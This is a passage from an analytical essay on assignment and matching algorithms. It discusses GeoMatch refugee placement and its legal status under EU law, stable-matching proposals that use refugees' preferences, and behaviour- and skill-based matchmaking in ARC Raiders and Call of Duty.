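In the Netherlands, GeoMatch is one step in a longer procedure, which Alajak and colleagues reconstructed from 35 documents obtained through freedom of information requests. A staff member at the Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers interviews the refugee. GeoMatch then suggests three of the country's 35 labour market regions, and the staff member can add up to three more. A different official picks one of these regions.

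Staff cannot see why the program suggested a region, so they can't explain the suggestion to the refugee or spot mistakes in its reasoning. The agency's website briefly mentions the program, but staff have no set procedure for explaining it, and the refugee has no direct say in the final choice. The documents also show that age and the month of assignment influenced the predictions far more than work experience did. Work experience may still have affected placement, since age could affect employment equally in every region and so not change which one is suggested. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the agency's description of a system that matches refugees' skills to regional needs.

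The Swiss trial does not resolve these complaints, and one of its results makes them more pressing. Officers accepted 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones. They could not tell the two apart. Many of the overrides concerned family ties or medical needs, so the officers seem to have caught cases in which the law or a person's health required a particular canton, but not cases in which the match was poor. The high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence that experienced staff agreed with the program.

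This matters in European law because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, a person can demand human review, give her point of view and contest the decision.

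Article 22 can apply to a system even if an official approves its results. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 could cover a placement program if officers accept its advice 97% of the time. The Dutch procedure is less likely to be covered, because the final official may choose among up to six regions, half of them suggested by staff. A court would probably want to know how often that official departs from GeoMatch's suggestions, and why.

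The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to a list of high-risk uses. In migration, the list covers examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, along with certain risk assessments, lie detectors and systems for identifying people. It does not mention placing people who already have permission to stay. A placement program might fall under the entry on eligibility for essential public services, but GeoMatch is used to decide where people receive housing and support, not whether they do.

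If a court or regulator classed it as high-risk, the agency would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, have trained people oversee it and tell refugees it was in use. A refugee could also ask for a clear explanation of the program's role in her placement. The original timetable applied these duties from August 2026, with extra time until 2030 for systems that public authorities were already using. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main date to as late as December 2027.

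Neither law binds the Swiss agency directly. Switzerland's own data protection law gives people a right to human review, but only of decisions made entirely by machine. Its Asylum Act lets a person contest her allocation to a canton only on the grounds that it separates her family. A refugee who believes that GeoMatch predicted her job prospects wrongly therefore cannot appeal on that ground. Even under EU law, she could at most obtain an explanation and a new decision by a human, who might send her to the same place.

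### Asking refugees where they want to live

An agency could ask refugees where they want to live before placing them, instead of letting them object afterwards. In a 2023 article, the economists David Delacrétaz, Scott Duke Kominers and Alexander Teytelboym proposed several procedures that use refugees' rankings of places and, where appropriate, the priorities of host communities.

Their model differs from college admissions because families come in different sizes and need different services, such as school places or medical care. As a result, a stable assignment may not exist. Suppose the town of Hill has two beds and Lake has one. Sami and Mina are single, and the Rahimis are a couple, who can only fit in Hill.

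| Refugees | Ranking of towns | Town | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sami | Lake, Hill | Hill | Sami, the Rahimis, Mina |
| Mina | Hill, Lake | Lake | Mina, Sami |
| The Rahimis | Hill | | |

If the Rahimis live in Hill and Mina in Lake, Sami has no home. He has priority over the Rahimis in Hill, so he takes their place. That leaves a spare bed in Hill, which Mina takes. Sami then moves to Lake, which he prefers. Now only Mina lives in Hill, and the Rahimis have priority over her, so they return. Mina goes back to Lake, where she has priority over Sami, and he is homeless again. With three single people and no couple, deferred acceptance would have produced a stable assignment.

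Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym therefore relax some of the usual requirements. One of their approaches starts from an existing assignment and lets families exchange places if all of them prefer the result and each place can provide the services they need. The starting point could be GeoMatch's plan. If Karim would rather live in Zurich and Lina in Jura, they could swap, but their average predicted time in work would fall from 32.5% to 25%.

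An agency that thought this swap reduced employment too much could set a minimum for average employment, as in the procedure by Acharya and colleagues. A minimum of 30% would block this swap but allow others that reduce employment less. To set the minimum, the agency would have to decide openly how much employment it was willing to give up to meet refugees' wishes. At present it gives up none, outside the legal exceptions.

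The three economists' simulations with American resettlement data suggest that such procedures could place people in locations they prefer while respecting communities' priorities. But many refugees also care about who else lives in a place, and the procedures may then no longer guarantee that reporting preferences honestly is in their interest. Refugees may also know too little about some locations to compare them. A person from Kabul, for example, may have heard of Zurich and Geneva but not of Jura.

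GeoMatch could help with that. Alajak and colleagues write that in Canada, its developers first designed it as a guide to show immigrants places they might have overlooked. They recommend that the Dutch agency use it only as a guide, with a full explanation and no obligation to follow the advice. A refugee could then see that her predicted chances were better in Jura than in Zurich and decide whether the difference was enough for her to choose Jura. The quotas would still limit how many people could choose Zurich, so the agency would need a fair way to decide who chose first.

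## Company data: online games that group players by behaviour

An online game may place a player in ten groups in one evening, each with different strangers, and the company can record what everybody does in every group. A refugee in Switzerland, by comparison, gets one placement and may have to live with it for years. Players can also leave easily, by quitting the session or switching to another game, so their departures are better evidence of dissatisfaction than moves between Swiss cantons.

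### How a game fills a session

A player who wants to start a game joins a queue, and a matchmaking program picks people from the queue to share a session. It usually looks for players near the same server, because distance makes the game respond slowly. Skill-based matchmaking also looks for players of similar ability, and behaviour-based matchmaking looks for players who treat others in similar ways. The stricter the program is, the longer people wait. Roughly,

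*wait = places in the session / (players joining per minute × share who are suitable)*.

Suppose a session has 20 places and a tenth of players are suitable for it. In a region where 600 players a minute join the queue, the session fills in 20 seconds. In a region where only 30 join, it takes nearly seven minutes, and many people would rather accept a worse match than wait that long. A program can start with strict matching limits and relax them as the wait grows, but players in small regions then get looser matches than players in large ones.

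ARC Raiders, made by the Swedish studio Embark, uses behaviour-based matchmaking. Players, alone or in squads of two or three, enter a map full of hostile machines, collect equipment and try to get out alive. A stranger who kills them can take what they have found.

Peaceful players want to avoid fighters, while some fighters may want to meet peaceful players because they are easy to rob. If both could choose whom they play with, they might behave like X and Y in the earlier example, where X follows Y from group to group and no arrangement lasts. Embark prevents this by choosing the sessions itself.

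### What the rating measures

Embark's May 2026 notes on matchmaking in ARC Raiders set out two aims: players should never be sure whom they can trust, but dedicated fighters should not keep overwhelming players less interested in fighting. Sorting players perfectly by behaviour would defeat the first aim, because a player who met only peaceful strangers could trust them all.

The system therefore only changes the odds of meeting certain kinds of players. Mein-MMO's *ARC Raiders finally breaks down matchmaking, debunking myths* explains that players who change their behaviour will meet different people, but that peaceful players are not guaranteed peaceful company. According to the gaming guide AllThings.How, players cannot see their rating, and a change in conduct takes several rounds to noticeably affect whom they meet.

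The studio has not published the formula, so outsiders do not know how much each action counts or how long the program makes a player wait for a closer match. Kicevski (2026), in *ARC Raiders Says Queue Teaming Fell 85% in 5 Days*, reports that the studio uses its own machine-learning models to detect cheating, but that does not mean it uses them to rate playstyles.

Players have tried to work out the rules anyway. Insider Gaming's *Embark Studios Confirms Exactly How ARC Raiders Matchmaking Works* reports that most fans believed they could "cheat" their way into friendly sessions. Like the listeners in the music-player experiment, they had a reason to change their behaviour to suit what they thought the algorithm measured.

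A robber could gain most from this. Suppose the rating were the share of a player's last 20 rounds in which she started a fight, and anyone at 25% or below met mostly peaceful strangers. The robber could attack in 5 of every 20 rounds and still keep meeting victims who did not expect it. Counting only the last 8 rounds would not help, because she could attack in 2 of every 8. Lowering the 25% limit would help, but it would also exclude some peaceful players from that group because they had fired first out of fear.

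### Deciding what counts as aggression

In May, Embark corrected two errors in how it rated players' behaviour. According to PC Gamer's *embark busts 9 myths about arc raiders aggression based matchmaking*, it stopped treating self-defence the same as starting a fight. It also gave less weight to rounds in which a player did very little, such as arriving and surrendering at once. These rounds had affected ratings more than the studio expected, and they might have given players an easy way to fake a peaceful record.

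On 7 July, GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Now Tracks Your Playstyle Across Different Squad Sizes* reported that Embark had begun rating players separately for each squad size. Suppose a player starts a fight in 80% of her rounds with friends and in none of her rounds alone. If she plays equally often both ways, a single rating would put her at 40%, which is wrong for both. The rating would misrepresent what she wants even though she has not tried to mislead anyone. A housing office could make the same mistake if it used how someone had lived with her brother to predict how she would live with strangers.

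Two weeks later, Embark began testing stricter grouping by playstyle and squad size, and warned that players might wait longer. This mainly addressed externalities. One aggressive player can spoil a round for many people who did not want to fight, and grouping aggressive players together confines much of that harm to people who do the same to others. But the peaceful players this protects may also have to wait longer for a game.

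GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes matchmaking even friendlier as players continue to leave* quotes Embark admitting that matching needed most improvement at quiet hours, in certain regions and under some map conditions. These are likely to be the times when the fewest players are queuing. The headline suggests the game was also losing players, which makes strict grouping harder. Grouping also protects some players less than others. PC Gamer puts most players in the middle of the scale, where hostile sessions are much more common.

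On 28 July, Embark extended its May change on self-defence and began counting only the fights a player chooses to start. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes it official* reports that this was a trial, with a survey for players, and that Embark went ahead with it because players liked the May change. Under the original rule, a peaceful player who shot back at a robber risked meeting more robbers later, so she had some reason to let him take her things.

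PC Gamer's *Arc Raiders is changing its matchmaking again* explains that, under the new rule, a whole squad counts as defending if an enemy player damages, downs or knocks out any of its members. Software can apply this test easily, but the test could miss things a human witness would notice. A player might block a doorway until a stranger shoots him, then kill the stranger and count as the defender. Someone who fires first because an armed stranger has crept up behind her might count as the aggressor.

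### Keeping known groups apart

In September, Embark dealt with players who arranged to enter the same solo session and attack people who were playing alone. These players resembled a blocking group, because they preferred being placed together and could often arrange it by coordinating when they joined the queue. They also misreported by entering as solo players when they were a team, and their behaviour harmed the people they attacked.

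Embark began keeping known groups in separate sessions. This resembles Herings and Zhou's proposal to forbid certain pairs, although Embark did it to protect other players, not to make a stable assignment possible. The studio can enforce this because it decides who enters every session.

Kicevski reports that after five days this kind of teaming had fallen by 85%, and the share of spoiled rounds from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 300. The two figures are consistent, since the second is a fall of 83%. But both depend on how Embark detects teams. If it counts only groups it already knows about, separating them lowers the count almost automatically, and undetected groups are never counted. Players also had only five days to find a way round the ban.

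Embark found no meaningful effect on waiting times, which is plausible because a player kept apart from a few friends can be matched with almost everyone else in the queue. Players are still allowed to team up with strangers they meet during a round, so the ban doesn't prevent the spontaneous cooperation that many people enjoy.

### An opt-out from combat

From 13 to 20 October, Embark Studios let players choose before each round between the ordinary game and a mode in which they could not damage each other (*We're testing a PvE Toggle*, 2026). In this "player versus environment" (PvE) mode, people fought only the machines. These rounds did not affect a player's rating for the ordinary game, so nobody could use them to build a peaceful record and then go back to robbing people.

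Embark lowered the value of the equipment players could find in the peaceful mode, raised it slightly in the ordinary game, and kept some special conditions out of the peaceful mode. Players who chose the peaceful mode therefore gave something up, which makes their choice stronger evidence of their preference than a survey answer. But some who stayed in the ordinary game may have done so for the equipment rather than the combat.

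To justify the test, Embark divided its players "by how they most like to play". It put 37% in a friendly cooperative group, 27% in a mixed group and 34% in a group that wanted only to fight other players. It did not explain whether it based the groups on ratings, survey answers or both. The figures add up to 98%, and GamesRadar+ guesses in *Arc Raiders say fine, here's a "limited test" of PvE co-op* that the missing 2% is a rounding error. But rounding three figures to the nearest whole number can lose at most 1.5 points, so Embark may have left some players out.

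Players who like friendly cooperation may want to meet more strangers, as long as the strangers don't shoot, so the headline of *Arc Raiders Will Test a PvE-Only Toggle Next Month* (Schroth, 2026) misdescribes the 37% as players who "want to avoid each other". The 37% also differs from the share of players who wanted less fighting. More than 70% of the friendly group wanted fewer hostile encounters, but so did 40% of the group that preferred combat, perhaps because they were tired of ambushes or wanted easier victims.

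Embark later published figures from the test itself. They measure different things from the 37%.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 37% | Players whom Embark classed as friendly and cooperative |
| 51% | Surveyed players who had expressed interest in a PvE option before the test |
| Nearly half | Rounds that people played in the peaceful mode during the test |
| 86% | Survey respondents who wanted to keep the mode after the test |

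Players completed more than 30 million peaceful rounds. *ARC Raiders Concludes PvE Test Run and Confirms Next Steps* (Connolly, 2026) reports that Embark nevertheless called the test "polarizing" when it ended. That was a first impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the 86%. People who enjoyed the mode may have been more likely to fill in the survey, but even among respondents who mainly liked combat, only about 30% were neutral or opposed to keeping it.

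Embark Studios' *PvE is returning to Topside* (2026), published on 30 November, announced that the mode would return permanently on 8 December under the name Ceasefire. It also reported that most players had used the mode for a calmer round, to finish a task or try a new weapon, and then gone back to the ordinary game. A choice before each round lets players say which kind of company they want that night, which a rating based on past rounds can't show.

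Players still imposed externalities on each other after combat between players was removed. Some used a charging move to push others off ledges, blocked doorways and exits, or grabbed the rewards after others had defeated a large machine. They had less to fear from the people they annoyed because those people could not shoot them. In Ceasefire, the charging move will not affect other players, and people will be able to push past anyone blocking their way. Players will still compete for rewards, partly because Embark wants them to.

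### What happens to those who stay

When friendlier players moved to the peaceful mode, sessions in the ordinary game became more aggressive and waits got longer, especially in smaller regions. Players complained about both changes, and Embark saw them in its own data.

This can happen even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a region has 40 peaceful, 30 mixed and 30 aggressive players, and the program fills each session from them at random. A player who joins 19 strangers can expect about six of them to be aggressive. If 30 peaceful and 10 mixed players opt out, half of the remaining 60 are aggressive, and a player who stays can expect to meet nine or ten. Sessions also take longer to fill. Some of the remaining mixed players may then leave too, as people did in the two-building and kibbutz examples.

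The change in aggressive players' sessions suggests that the rating sorted players fairly loosely, as Embark had always said. If it had completely separated peaceful players from aggressive ones, the departures would have had little effect on those sessions. The change could also mean that players who moved between modes saved their aggression for the ordinary game. Embark thinks novelty explains some of the effect, since the test lasted only a week and many people wanted to try the mode while they could.

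Patrick Söderlund, Embark's former chief executive, says in GamesRadar+'s *A permanent Arc Raiders PvE mode would be easy to add* that the studio hesitated over the mode because the threat from other players creates tension, but that after trying it the studio thought "maybe people can choose what they like". An opt-out does harm the players who stay. But without one, peaceful players have to serve as allies or victims in a game that other people enjoy more, much as the housing office would keep Ben in a flat for Chloe's benefit. Other players' enjoyment is a weak reason to deny people a choice in a game they buy for fun.

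Ceasefire will always be available on at least one map, but the map will change, and GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders devs reveal "our first permanent take on PvE"* notes that it may not be the one a player wants. The best equipment will be rarer in Ceasefire because, Embark says, players escaped with their finds in about 90–95% of peaceful rounds. At launch, players also won't be able to combine Ceasefire with special conditions such as night raids. These limits make it slightly less attractive to leave the ordinary game, so they will probably keep more peaceful players there, whether or not Embark chose them for that reason.

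The game did not lose players overall during the test. VGC's *After experimenting with a PvE mode* (2026) shows that the number of people playing at once on the PC platform Steam rose sharply in October. But Embark had scheduled a major update for 8 October, five days before the test began, so the rise can't be attributed to the opt-out alone.

A version of the game being tested in China may avoid splitting the player pool. Insider Gaming's *ARC Raiders PvE ‘Rebellion’ Map Condition Being Tested in China* describes a condition, apparently discovered by fans, in which players cannot hurt each other until someone deliberately starts a "rebellion". The game then identifies that person to everyone in the session as a traitor. This rule would make a peaceful record much less useful to a robber, because she would have to reveal herself before attacking. It would also remove most of the uncertainty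 that Embark considers central to the game.

### Activision's test of skill matching

Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, tested how grouping affects players with a proper control group. Its test concerned skill, not conduct. Activision has not published its exact rating formula, but the Elo system, developed for chess, shows how such ratings can work. If players A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, A's expected score, which is her chance of winning if draws are impossible, is

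*E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*.

After the game, her rating changes by *K × (result − E_A)*, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. If *K* is 20, a loss to an equal opponent lowers her rating by 10 points. A player who deliberately loses ten such games drops by 100 points, and against opponents at her new rating she can expect to win 64% of the time instead of 50%. Players can therefore also misreport through their behaviour in skill-based systems.

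In early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching for half of the North American players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, without telling them, and left it unchanged for the rest. It published the results that July in a white paper on the role of skill in matchmaking. Under looser matching, the bottom 90% of players by skill were less likely to return within two weeks, and only the top 10% returned more often. Most players also quit more matches.

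The best players seem to have gained because they met weaker opponents, whose losses were an externality of the looser rule. Activision argued that the damage would eventually spread. If the weakest players left, those just above them would start losing more and leave too, until even strong players ran out of people they could easily beat. The test showed the first of these departures but was too short to show the rest.

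Activision's evidence is stronger than Embark's because Activision chose at random who got the looser rule, whereas ARC Raiders players chose their own mode. But Activision measured whether players came back, which doesn't show that they enjoyed themselves, since a player can return every night to a game he wishes he played less.

In November 2025, after long-standing complaints about skill matching, Activision reversed course and released Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 with a default system that gave skill very little weight. Comparing the game's popularity with its predecessors' would not isolate the effect of this change, because the maps, weapons and competing games had changed too. The reversal suggests that complaints can influence a company more than its own data. If the players who complain most are also the most skilled, the company may favour those who gain from loose matching at the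 expense of those who leave without complaining.

### What companies choose to measure and publish

A company can also design its matchmaking to keep people playing. In 2017, Zhengxing Chen and colleagues, some of them at the publisher Electronic Arts, proposed a system that would choose opponents to minimize the risk that players quit, instead of always making matches even. It would predict that risk partly from each player's recent wins and losses. Someone close to quitting might get an easier opponent, who would be more likely to lose so that another customer keeps playing. The proposal was based on simulations, which don't show that any particular game works this way. Players could not easily detect such a system because they see only their own matches.

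Outsiders have difficulty interpreting the figures that companies release. Embark published the share of rounds in the peaceful mode but not how much more aggressive the other sessions became or how much longer people waited. An assigner would most need those figures to judge an opt-out. Embark had reasons to present a popular new feature well, though it did disclose the harm. Activision's white paper defended a practice that many of its customers disliked. Companies could make such results more useful by announcing their measures before a test and reporting them separately for players who opt out and those who stay, in both large and small regions.

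Game data is also of limited use for assigning homes because the stakes in games are lower. A player who meets a robber loses some virtual equipment and perhaps half an hour before joining a new group, while a tenant with a hostile flatmate may lose sleep for months. People probably experiment more and treat strangers worse when the consequences end with the round. A housing office could borrow the idea of rating people separately for different kinds of company, but it would have far fewer observations of each tenant, and a wrong rating could leave someone without a home.
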